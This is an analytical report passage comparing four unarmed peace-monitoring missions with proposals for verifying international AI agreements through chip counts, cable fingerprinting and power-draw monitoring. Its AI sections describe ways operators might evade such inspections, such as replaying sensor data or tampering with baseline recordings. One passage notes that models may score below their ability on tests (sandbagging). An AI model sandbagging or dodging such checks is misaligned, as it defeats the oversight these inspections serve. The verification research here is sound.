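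Walter found that only one of seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, although such wars should be easier to settle if disarmament is the obstacle, since a group that gets its own state can keep its army. Governments probably fear that giving up territory will invite further demands. Walter also found that former enemies felt safer, and were more likely to carry out an agreement, when each could keep some weapons that the other could see.

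## Four monitoring missions in ethnic conflicts

Between 1997 and 2011, outsiders monitored peace agreements in Northern Ireland, Kosovo, Sri Lanka and the Indonesian province of Aceh. The monitors were unarmed and needed the consent of people who had recently been fighting. The main armed groups in Northern Ireland and Aceh disarmed, but Sri Lanka and Kosovo went back to full-scale war.

### Northern Ireland: disarmament without photographs

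For about thirty years the Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to unite Northern Ireland with the Irish Republic. Its supporters were mostly Catholic. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom, and loyalist armed groups fought on their side. In August 1997 the British and Irish governments agreed to create the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) to oversee the disposal of both sides' weapons. Its members were a retired Canadian general, John de Chastelain, a Finnish brigadier, Tauno Nieminen, and an American diplomat (Andrew Sens from 1999).

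The IRA did not accept that it had lost and refused to do anything that looked like surrender. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set a target of two years for decommissioning all paramilitary weapons, but the IRA gave up none in that time. It let two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspect some of its arms dumps in 2000 and 2001, and began to give up weapons in October 2001. After the second round, the IICD's *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2002) described the material only as "a varied and substantial quantity". The commission promised to give the two governments an inventory when it had finished.

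This vagueness contributed to the failure of two political deals. In October 2003 de Chastelain could tell the press only that the IRA had put light, medium and heavy weapons beyond use, and the unionist leader David Trimble halted a planned deal to restore Northern Ireland's power-sharing government. Another deal collapsed in late 2004 when Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party, by then the largest unionist party, insisted on photographs and the IRA refused. Paisley had said publicly that the IRA should be humiliated, and the IRA feared that photographs would do that.

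In September 2005 the IRA gave up what it said were all its remaining weapons. De Chastelain and Nieminen handled every one, working from six in the morning until late at night for several days. The law did not let them record serial numbers. In the IICD's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), de Chastelain explains why they thought they had seen everything. The IRA had told them so, and the amounts matched the security forces' estimates. Much of the ammunition was loose and of many sizes, as if people had gathered it from scattered hiding places. The commissioners had also heard that IRA members were searching the country for weapons.

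The estimates were fairly weak evidence, because they gave only a range for each type of weapon. If the range for rifles had been 800 to 1,200, to use invented figures, the IRA could have handed over 900 and kept 300 without contradicting it. De Chastelain acknowledged that somebody might one day come across IRA weapons in a field.

Two clergymen, the Methodist Harold Good and the Catholic Alec Reid, watched the work from beginning to end. In *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid* (2005), they declared the IRA's disarmament certain "beyond any shadow of doubt". They could confirm that the commissioners had dealt with the weapons they described, but could not know whether the IRA had others. They also denied that the IRA had appointed them, and said that someone closely involved in the peace process had approached them. Paisley replied the next day, in *Statement by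 Ian Paisley* (2005), that the two men had arrived with the IRA and that neither the commission nor the government had chosen them. Unionists would have found witnesses of their own choosing more convincing, but the IRA might not have admitted them.

The British and Irish governments accepted the IICD's finding. They also had a second body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, to judge whether paramilitary groups had given up violence and crime. Its four members came from Britain, Ireland, Northern Ireland and the United States. In January 2006 the IICD stood by its finding in response to security assessments that the IRA had kept some guns. That April the monitoring commission reported that the IRA had given up all the weapons under its control. The monitoring commission published its twenty-sixth and last report after seven years (Independent Monitoring Commission, 2011).

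This division of labour was useful because the IICD needed the paramilitaries' confidence to get at their weapons, and would have lost it by also publishing accusations against them. In May 2007 Paisley became First Minister in a government shared with Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally. The inspections were only part of the reason, since Sinn Féin had also agreed by then to support the police.

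The main loyalist groups gave up their weapons in 2009 and 2010. The IICD published its final report in July 2011 without an inventory. Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* quotes the commission's explanation that the details might encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed. The US State Department now holds the records. 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published* reports that Peter Robinson, Paisley's successor as First Minister, attacked the omission. Withholding the inventory protected the armed groups but broke a promise to the public, because de Chastelain had told reporters in 2005 that they would eventually see it.

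### Aceh: weapons in exchange for troop withdrawals

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had fought for independence from Indonesia since 1976, in a war that killed about 15,000 people. In December 2004 a tsunami devastated Aceh, bringing foreign aid workers to the province and drawing new attention to the conflict. Ahtisaari led peace talks in Helsinki, and in August 2005 the two sides signed an agreement that gave Aceh self-government within Indonesia. Both sides wanted the European Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to monitor the agreement.

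The Aceh Monitoring Mission started work on 15 September with 240 unarmed monitors from the EU, Norway, Switzerland and five ASEAN countries. Beeck writes in *Re-paving the road to peace* that the Europeans had experience of such missions, while the Southeast Asians knew the local culture, religion and language better. The head of the mission, Pieter Feith, reported to the EU's foreign policy chief.

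GAM had to hand over 840 working weapons, a quarter of them each month from September to December. After each instalment, the government had to withdraw a quarter of the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside Aceh. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes an Indonesian officer who said the army wanted to see the decommissioning first. GAM therefore had to act first each month, but it risked only a quarter of the weapons before learning whether the government would respond.

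GAM told the monitors the general area of each handover two days ahead and the exact place three hours ahead. Monitors registered and photographed the weapons, checked that they worked, and sawed them into three pieces in front of villagers and reporters. Government representatives also examined the weapons and could dispute them, but the mission made the final decision.

| Month in 2005 | Weapons handed over | Weapons accepted | Soldiers withdrawn | Police withdrawn |
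|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 279 | 243 | 6,671 | 1,300 |
| October | 291 | 233 | 6,097 | 1,050 |
| November | 286 | 222 | 5,596 | 1,350 |
| December | 162 | 142 | 7,628 | 2,150 |
| Sum | 1,018 | 840 | 25,992 | 5,850 |

The monitors counted the departing soldiers at the ports. The official totals, 25,890 soldiers and 5,791 police, are slightly lower than the sums of the monthly figures. AsiaNews' *Jakarta completes army withdrawal from Aceh* gives the Indonesian commander's figure of 24,125 soldiers. The number who remained mattered more, because the agreement limited the government to 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police in Aceh. In January and February 2006 the monitors visited army and police units to check their numbers.

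Two disputes tested the arrangement. The government rejected 52 home-made grenade launchers because the rules described a standard firearm as factory-made, but the mission accepted them because they worked. After the November handover, GAM announced it had no more weapons, then produced the rest only after intense negotiations. Reuters' *Last rebel guns destroyed in Indonesia's Aceh* (2005) describes how an Indonesian general, a former rebel commander and the head of the mission cut up the last weapons with circular saws.

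The figure of 840 was negotiated, and GAM probably had more guns. Beeck cites estimates of 3,000 to 5,000 fighters, about one in three of them armed, which would mean roughly 1,000 to 1,700 weapons. GAM's leaders confirmed in writing that no weapons remained under their command, but Beeck writes that GAM never claimed to have handed in everything. Because the number was fixed, the monitors only had to certify that GAM had delivered what it promised. They did not have to prove that it had nothing left, the problem that troubled de Chastelain.

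GAM was open about its weapons but kept its members' names secret. Its fighters did not register at the weapons handovers. An Indonesian general demanded 3,000 names before the government would pay for the fighters' return to civilian life, but GAM feared for their safety and refused, which delayed the payments for months. In late 2006 it gave the list to the monitors, who passed it to the government's reintegration agency.

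In December 2005 the International Crisis Group's *Aceh* (2005) judged that the peace process was "working beyond all expectations". Only three incidents between GAM and the army came to light in 2006, and none escalated. The mission left on 15 December 2006. Four days earlier, Irwandi Yusuf, who had represented GAM at the destruction of its weapons, had won the election for governor. On the day the monitors left, demonstrators demanded action on wartime abuses, which the EU had kept out of the mission's mandate. GAM's military command had survived under a new name.

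### Sri Lanka: counting violations of a failing ceasefire

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, wanted a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority. In February 2002 they signed a Norwegian-brokered ceasefire with the government, which the Sinhalese majority dominated. Both parties and neighbouring India wanted only Norwegians to monitor the truce, but Norway brought in Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland to avoid being both mediator and sole monitor. Norway still chose every head of the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission and contributed the most money and staff.

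*Pawns of Peace* (Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues, 2011) is an evaluation of the peace effort, written for Norway's aid agency. It draws on the mission's final report and interviews with its former leaders. The mission began with 23 people and never had more than 45 in the field. The monitors rarely patrolled at night and had no radar or helicopters. They watched the Tigers' main stronghold from an office in government territory. They monitored the sea from navy boats, which made them dependent on the government and exposed them to attack by the Tigers.

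Local committees with members from both sides handled complaints first, and the Nordic monitors stepped in when a committee could not agree. Over nearly six years the mission received 13,026 complaints and ruled that 4,173 were violations.

| Party | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil Tigers | 3,827 | 92% |
| Government | 346 | 8% |

Child recruitment accounted for 1,743 of the Tigers' violations. These figures are a poor guide to which side did more to destroy the truce because, as one of the mission's heads explained, an air strike counted the same as the recruitment of one child. The ceasefire also put no limit on the government's arms purchases, so buying the heavy weapons that later helped it win the war didn't count as a violation. The mission stopped publishing the counts in 2006 because it thought they were misleading.

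Many Sinhalese believed that the monitors favoured the Tigers, despite the rulings. An incident at sea in 2003 did lasting damage. The navy alerted the mission to a suspected Tiger supply ship, as it had agreed to do, and the monitors asked the Tigers whether the ship was theirs. The Tigers said no, but the ship turned round and vanished. The government had the head of mission, the Norwegian general Tryggve Tellefsen, sent home that October. In surveys from 2002 to 2005, about 30 per cent of Sri Lankans called the mission impartial and effective, while the share who thought it ineffective rose from around 15 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

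The monitors were better at stopping small confrontations. In 2003 government troops surrounded a group of LTTE fighters north of the port of Trincomalee. The fighters threatened to kill themselves, the army threatened to attack and the LTTE threatened to send reinforcements. Monitors negotiated a way out and took the fighters away. Fortna's findings suggest that unarmed observers can help prevent the kind of accidental war this standoff could have started.

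In May 2006 the EU put the Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations. The Tigers then refused monitors from Sweden, Denmark and Finland, the three Nordic countries in the EU. The mission lost most of its staff, including its Swedish head, Ulf Henricsson, who had written a memo in April about the possible consequences of a ban. Norway and Iceland sent some replacements. Norway was reluctant to fill every post, partly because it wanted the Tigers to feel the effects of their decision.

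By then the two sides were openly at war, but neither wanted the blame for ending the ceasefire. The mission had no governing body that could withdraw it or change its task, and the agreement did not say when the mission should leave. Sørbø and colleagues conclude that it became a "diplomatic fig leaf" for both parties. *Country Reports on Terrorism 2008* (2009), by the US government's Office of the Coordinator for Counterterrorism, dates the formal end of the ceasefire to 16 January 2008. The army destroyed the Tigers in May 2009.

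### Kosovo: verifiers under a threat of air strikes

Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. In 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began attacking Serbian forces, whose response helped drive about 300,000 people from their homes. On 13 October the American envoy Richard Holbrooke and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed on a mission of up to 2,000 unarmed "verifiers". NATO authorised air strikes on Yugoslavia the same day. Loquai reports in *Kosovo* that people at the talks thought this threat had made Milošević give in.

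The mission belonged to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members included the United States, Russia and nearly every European country. The OSCE (1998) announced on 17 October that an American diplomat, William Walker, would lead it. Loquai, who is critical of NATO, complains that the OSCE's chairman skipped the usual consultations and named Walker eight days before member states formally created the mission.

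Milošević had promised the verifiers complete freedom of movement, and NATO monitored from the air, but governments were slow to send staff. In mid-December the mission had 803 members, nearly half of them local drivers, interpreters and secretaries. It reached only about 65 per cent of its planned strength before it left.

Yugoslavia had to withdraw troops and police, but the KLA had signed no agreement. At first Yugoslavia largely complied, and the KLA moved back into the areas its forces had left. Some KLA members said openly that they still hoped to bring NATO into the war. Serbian commanders complained that they had to observe limits while the KLA acted freely. Fighting increased from December, and Yugoslav forces often responded disproportionately.

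On 15 January 1999 Yugoslav forces attacked the village of Račak and killed 45 Albanians. The government said it had killed 15 terrorists in fighting. Balkan Witness' *The Kosovo Verification Mission* recounts that verifiers who saw bodies that day told reporters the dead looked like ordinary farmers, most of them in Wellington boots. Walker visited the next day. Ames and Taibbi's *Behind Racak* quotes him calling the killings a massacre and a crime against humanity, and blaming the government's security forces. Yugoslavia ordered him to leave, but the OSCE rejected the decision and he stayed.

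A Finnish forensic team later found no sign that the dead were anything but unarmed civilians, though it could not fully reconstruct what had happened because nobody had sealed off the site. Walker's judgement therefore has good support, but he gave it within hours, before any autopsies, which made it easier for Belgrade to present it as a pretext for bombing. People still disagree about his judgement. Kosovo Online's *WHO IS WHO* describes Walker as an honoured guest at Kosovo's annual commemoration of the killings, while the World Socialist Web Site's *The Milosevic Trial* (2002) called him a provocateur.

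Serbs suspected from the start that the mission was spying for the Americans. In *Verificator*, an article from the time, Serbian Digest expected "informers" among the verifiers. In March 2000 the Sunday Times, a British newspaper, reported that CIA officers had worked among the monitors, built contacts with the KLA and advised it. Walker told the paper that the agency could have placed people in the mission, but that nobody had told him. The newspaper's report is more serious than Schwarz's claim in *Goldene Schlüssel* that Walker himself had worked for the CIA. Schwarz gives no evidence for that claim. The Sunday Times relied on unnamed officials, as did the early reports of American spying through UNSCOM, and its report does not show that anyone falsified the mission's findings.

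The OSCE withdrew the verifiers on 20 March 1999, after peace talks had failed, saying it could no longer guarantee their safety. Loquai disputes this explanation because the verifiers had carried out 120 patrols without difficulty two days earlier. He thinks the main reason was to get them out before NATO attacked, which it did on 24 March. The verifiers had often calmed local clashes, and nobody replaced them while Yugoslav forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo.

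### How the four missions compare

| | Northern Ireland | Aceh | Sri Lanka | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Three foreign commissioners | EU and ASEAN countries, Norway and Switzerland | Five Nordic countries | OSCE members, under an American |
| Main secret | Methods and quantities | Names of fighters | Violation counts after 2006 | Possible intelligence work |
| Exchange | No fixed timetable | Weapons for troop withdrawals | Both stopped offensives, but neither disarmed | Limits on Yugoslavia only |
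| Backing | British and Irish governments | EU and ASEAN | No body above the head of mission | NATO's threat against Yugoslavia |

Neutrality depended less on where the monitors came from than on what else their governments were doing. Norway had no territorial or ethnic stake in Sri Lanka, but it also mediated the conflict and gave aid, so anger about the peace talks spread to the monitors. In Kosovo, an American led the verifiers while the United States was pressing for air strikes. In Aceh, a private organisation run by Ahtisaari mediated, and the monitors came from outside it.

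Destroying weapons in public, as in Aceh, might have failed in Northern Ireland because the IRA would have seen it as a surrender ceremony. GAM could accept it more easily because crowds could also watch Indonesian soldiers boarding ships. The IICD had no troop withdrawals to offer in return for each batch of weapons, and secrecy was one of the few things it could give the IRA.

Walter's argument about outside guarantees does not fit Aceh well. GAM disarmed while 14,700 Indonesian soldiers stayed in the province and no foreign army was ready to protect it. But it kept its command structure and probably some guns, so it could still defend itself to some extent. The Kosovo mission had by far the strongest military backing, but NATO threatened only one side, which gave the KLA a reason to keep fighting.

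Four missions are too few to separate the effects of these four features, which could combine in 16 ways even if each were only present or absent. The armed groups also differed in ways the monitors did not control. The IRA had been on ceasefire since 1997, and GAM had given up its demand for independence before the monitors arrived, while the Tigers and the KLA still hoped to win a state. Perhaps Aceh's monitors succeeded mainly because both sides had already decided to stop fighting.

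Single cases can still disprove general rules. The IRA disarmed without public proof, so public proof is not always necessary. Sri Lanka's monitors ruled against the Tigers nine times out of ten, yet the Tigers' enemies still thought the monitors were biased, so ruling mostly against one side does not always convince its opponents that monitors are neutral. Sometimes the order of events is also clear enough to show a cause, as when the Nordic mission lost most of its staff after the EU listed the Tigers as terrorists. The advantage of exchanging weapons for withdrawals in stages is less certain, because it was tried only in Aceh. Testing it would require studying other agreements with matched stages, including some that broke down.

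## What a third party could inspect in AI

What inspectors could check in AI depends on what an agreement limits. They could count chips and trace cables, much as the monitors in Aceh could hold a rifle, check that it worked and cut it into three pieces. But a model is a file, and nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous by looking at the file.

| What an agreement might limit | What it leaves behind | Why the trace may mislead |
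|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Thousands of chips running for weeks, and their electricity use | Several smaller sites can share one run |
| Use of chips | Patterns in power use and network traffic | Permitted work can hide forbidden work |
| Release of models | A public service, or a file that anyone can download | Private use leaves no public trace |
| Security standards | Locks, access records and network equipment | A thief's copy leaves the original in place |

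Most proposals focus on chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. The proposed agreements would usually cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban training above a set ceiling, and those ceilings vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

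*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centres did any other work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

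### Counting the chips

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each as powerful as NVIDIA's H100. The centre would draw roughly 100 megawatts. The government says the centre runs existing models for customers and trains nothing above the agreed ceiling.

Inspectors could already check how many chips a site holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would not have to test every chip. If the operator had replaced 1,000 of 100,000 chips with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, inspectors who tested 230 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. They could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

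Visiting inspectors would learn where the centre is and how much computing power it has. Baker argued in 2023 that governments had accepted riskier disclosures, since the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is reassuring for a commercial data centre, but less so for a military one whose owner fears an attack. Iran, for example, refused to let inspectors into its damaged nuclear sites. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which a government could move to secret locations while monitoring equipment inside kept running.

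A chip might also report its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The delays would show roughly where it was. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but an operator who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need better-protected chips, while inspectors with a list and a camera could start at once. More generally, they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. However, physical access is politically harder to accept because it brings more foreigners into the building.

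A correct count at declared sites doesn't rule out chips at undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found all those above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed the four smaller ones in the sample. Large sites need unusual cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

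Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million untraced. That is ten times as many as in the imaginary data centre, though they need not all be in one place or belong to one owner.

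Tracking new chips from the factory looks more promising than searching for the buildings that house them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could monitor these few suppliers, then check a sample of the chips wherever those chips ended up. They would still have to find the chips sold before the agreement.

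### Checking the work against the declaration

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are being used for. The operator could be required to keep detailed records, including copies of a model at different stages of training. Inspectors would then choose part of the work at random and repeat it on other computers. If the results roughly matched, the record would probably be genuine. Exact matches are hard to get because the same calculation can give slightly different results on each run. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might fake records that pass the test.

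The records also have to be complete. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this that would sit on every data cable between the centre and the outside world:

1. It rewrites the parts of each message, such as header numbers and timing, in which an operator could hide a signal.
2. It turns the contents into a hash, a short code that anyone with the same contents can reproduce but that does not reveal them.
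3. It sends the inspectors only the hashes. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see exactly what they receive.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility for checking.

If one record in 1,000 were false, a random check of 3,200 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. Like the coarse X-ray at Votkinsk, the device gives the other side enough to check a claim and little else. It would make the results of a secret training run hard to send out of the building, but it would not stop the run itself. People could still carry the results out on a disk or send them through a hidden radio, so the site would need guards. The device leaves customers' requests to the model unchanged, so operators could also hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device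 to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far they have published only a design.

### What electricity can reveal

Power meters are attractive because inspectors can own them and operators cannot rewrite their readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much computing an operator could hide from such a meter. The difficulty is that the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. The operator can run the declared work cheaply and spend the electricity it saves on secret work:

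hidden work ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared work + slack in overhead] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly need, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could need. The slack is the uncertainty about cooling, idling and other overheads. Suppose, with invented figures, that declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.5 units. Even with no slack, the operator could hide work equal to 40 per cent of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

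Kimpson and colleagues took these measurements on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. In the worst case, the meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. They calculated from the measurements that one disguise would hide at least 41 per cent. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent under the most favourable conditions, in which inspectors could also repeat the declared work and observe the chip's settings.

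The time needed to hide a forbidden training run depends heavily on the ceiling. The table gives this time for the imaginary data centre using these percentages, and assumes that each of the 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Ceiling on training (operations) | 116% hidden | 41% hidden | 5.9% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.4 hours | 7 hours | 2 days |
| 10²⁵ | 1 day | 3 days | 20 days |
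| 10²⁷ | 100 days | 9 months | 5.4 years |

The time estimates are rough, since newer chips may behave differently and the fastest number formats are less suitable for training. But the margin of error clearly matters far more when the limit is low. Inspectors who missed 5.9 per cent of the work at this site could still police a limit of 10²⁷ operations for years, but they could barely police a limit of 10²⁴.

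Inspectors can learn more from how a chip's current varies over time than from the total it draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from running a finished model and from other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training. The hardest to detect was mixing small training updates into ordinary use of the model, which the software caught 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. That rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a check for the brief dip in current as the model's weights change. Even a developer who escaped detection would lose time, because the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

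*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the chip's built-in sensors, which need no extra equipment and do not slow the work. But the operator's software reads those sensors, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings from permitted work.

Both methods need examples of forbidden work to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In the main test, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might cope by looking for alarms on thousands of chips at once, since a large training run would use many chips. However, this experiment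 used only one chip and a small model.

The method depends on setting the alarm level from recordings that haven't been tampered with. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to those recordings, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It gave no sign of a fault and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Measurements of electrical current can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used similar signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Inspectors would therefore need to keep the raw recordings in a sealed system and take away only the results.

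Scher and Thiergart favour a method that reveals less. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the huge updates that chips exchange when training a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine and guard the cables but would not need to see code. The method suits a data centre that only runs finished models, because it would prevent permitted large training runs as well as forbidden ones.

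### Testing a model without taking it

An agreement might also require inspectors to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The operator would not hand over the model's weights, and the inspectors would keep their questions secret so that the operator couldn't train the model to pass.

Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing that addresses this problem. Both sides approve a program in advance and supply their data in encrypted form. The chip runs only that program and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. They cite 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in the versions made by Intel and AMD and in related security features.

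Harack and colleagues propose that rivals also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The operator would send in the model, the inspectors would send in their tests, and neither could see what the other sent. The operator would record a hash of the weights while the model was in use, to prove later that it had submitted the right model. A weaker substitute would produce a different hash. No such centre exists, and Harack and colleagues list planning one among the research still to be done.

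Giving inspectors only pass or fail results would protect the weights well. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, contains eight trillion bits, while each result is one bit. Even a million tests would reveal only a tiny fraction of the file. But a single result may itself be secret, such as whether a military model can find a certain kind of target.

The test result may also be misleading. A model can score below its actual ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still at an early stage. Even if a secure test proves that the right model scored below the limit, the model may still be unsafe.

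Inspectors can check a release more easily when the model is public, because they can use it like anyone else. Baker and colleagues note, however, that a company might recognise the inspectors' accounts and give them different answers, and that public tests would miss a model used privately for cyberattacks. They suggest relying partly on whistleblowers to check security standards, because employees know whether the company follows its own rules from day to day.

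### What has changed since 2023

Baker compared AI inspection with nuclear arms control in 2023 and was cautiously hopeful, concluding that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. This preparation meant developing secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a modest first inspection system that governments could expand later. Baker pointed out that all the strongest nuclear systems had grown out of weaker ones.

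That argument relied on mechanisms built into chips. By 2025 Baker and colleagues had become more worried about the security of these mechanisms, because chip companies put speed first and a rival government may not trust the factory. If a flaw turned up once the chips were in use, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore described six layers of verification, any one of which might eventually be enough to answer all four questions.

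| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Record or restrict the chip's work | Hard to secure, and hard to repair later |
| Network taps | Compare data traffic with the declaration | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power and other sensors | Look for unexplained work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Report violations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
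| Staff interviews | Expose inconsistent accounts | People can agree on a lie |
| National intelligence | Find what the operator hides | Hard for other countries to check |

Governments could use the last three layers soonest, and these layers work better when a project involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal it.

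Most of the technical layers are still unproven against a government trying to cheat. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari would accept chips that show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than wait for chips that nobody can break into.

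The experiments with power cables are the clearest progress since 2023, because researchers can now measure how often a method fails. The experiments also showed that power totals alone are a weak check. Governments have done less to prepare. Ansari found that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own computing figures, without an independent technical check.

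### How AI differs from nuclear material

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a government that has some is likely to be asked why. AI chips used for customer service or medical research can be used to train a prohibited model the next day, so inspectors learn less from finding a chip than from finding a particle of weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors also have to deal with private companies, which build most frontier AI and want to keep secrets from both competitors and foreign governments.

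Removing 8 kg of plutonium from a plant should leave the IAEA's accounts 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the accounts still balance. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data. Inspection is therefore most useful before a model exists, or while its weights remain in a guarded building. Once someone has taken a copy out, inspectors could only look for the computers that run it.

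The amount of computing needed for a dangerous ability also falls as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantity of plutonium for decades. Suppose the amount of computing halved every year. A project that now needed 10,000 chips, enough to make its building noticeable in satellite images, would need only 1,000 in a little over three years, and its building could then look like an ordinary commercial one. Negotiators can take longer than that to agree on a text. Lowering the ceiling to keep up would bring many more sites under inspection and make small errors in the power accounts more serious.

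Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat and compare with an agreed standard, while AI researchers have no equivalent measurement of harm. Researchers can study what happens inside a model, but their methods are not yet good enough to settle an argument. The IAEA's laboratories can agree that a particle contains uranium enriched to 60 per cent, whereas two teams testing a model may ask different questions, get different scores and disagree about what the scores mean.

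### Where people are still needed

Good hardware would do some of the work that third parties do in other agreements. If both sides can examine a device and see everything it sends out, neither has to trust an outsider to keep its secrets or report honestly. The United States and China could then inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for rivals who have no processor that they both trust.

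Someone would still have to enter the building, because the devices are useless if the operator has run a second cable through the wall, and Kimpson's monitor is useless if the operator trained a model during the first recording. A rival's engineers could do these checks, but a host that feared spying might prefer a third party. The neutral data centre would need guards whom both governments trusted, or two sets of guards who watched each other.

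People would also have to decide what an alarm meant. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then, if necessary, moving to a closer investigation or a temporary pause at the site. Harack and colleagues consider allowing human judgement only in the rare cases when automatic checks give an unclear result. Those cases are the most likely to cause a dispute, and investigators would need to see more of the operator's secrets to resolve them.

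Each rival can repeat a chip count or a hash match for itself, but honest experts can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Rivals could write a pass mark into the agreement, but they would have to revise it as models changed, and each would suspect the other of wanting a mark that suited its own models. A third party with no model of its own would have less reason to favour either side. However, it would need experts who understood the newest systems, and most of them work for the companies it would inspect.

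## Outside inspectors at AI companies

A few independent experts already work inside AI companies, at the companies' invitation. How much they can find and how far others should believe them depend on who chooses them, who pays them, what they may see and who controls their reports.

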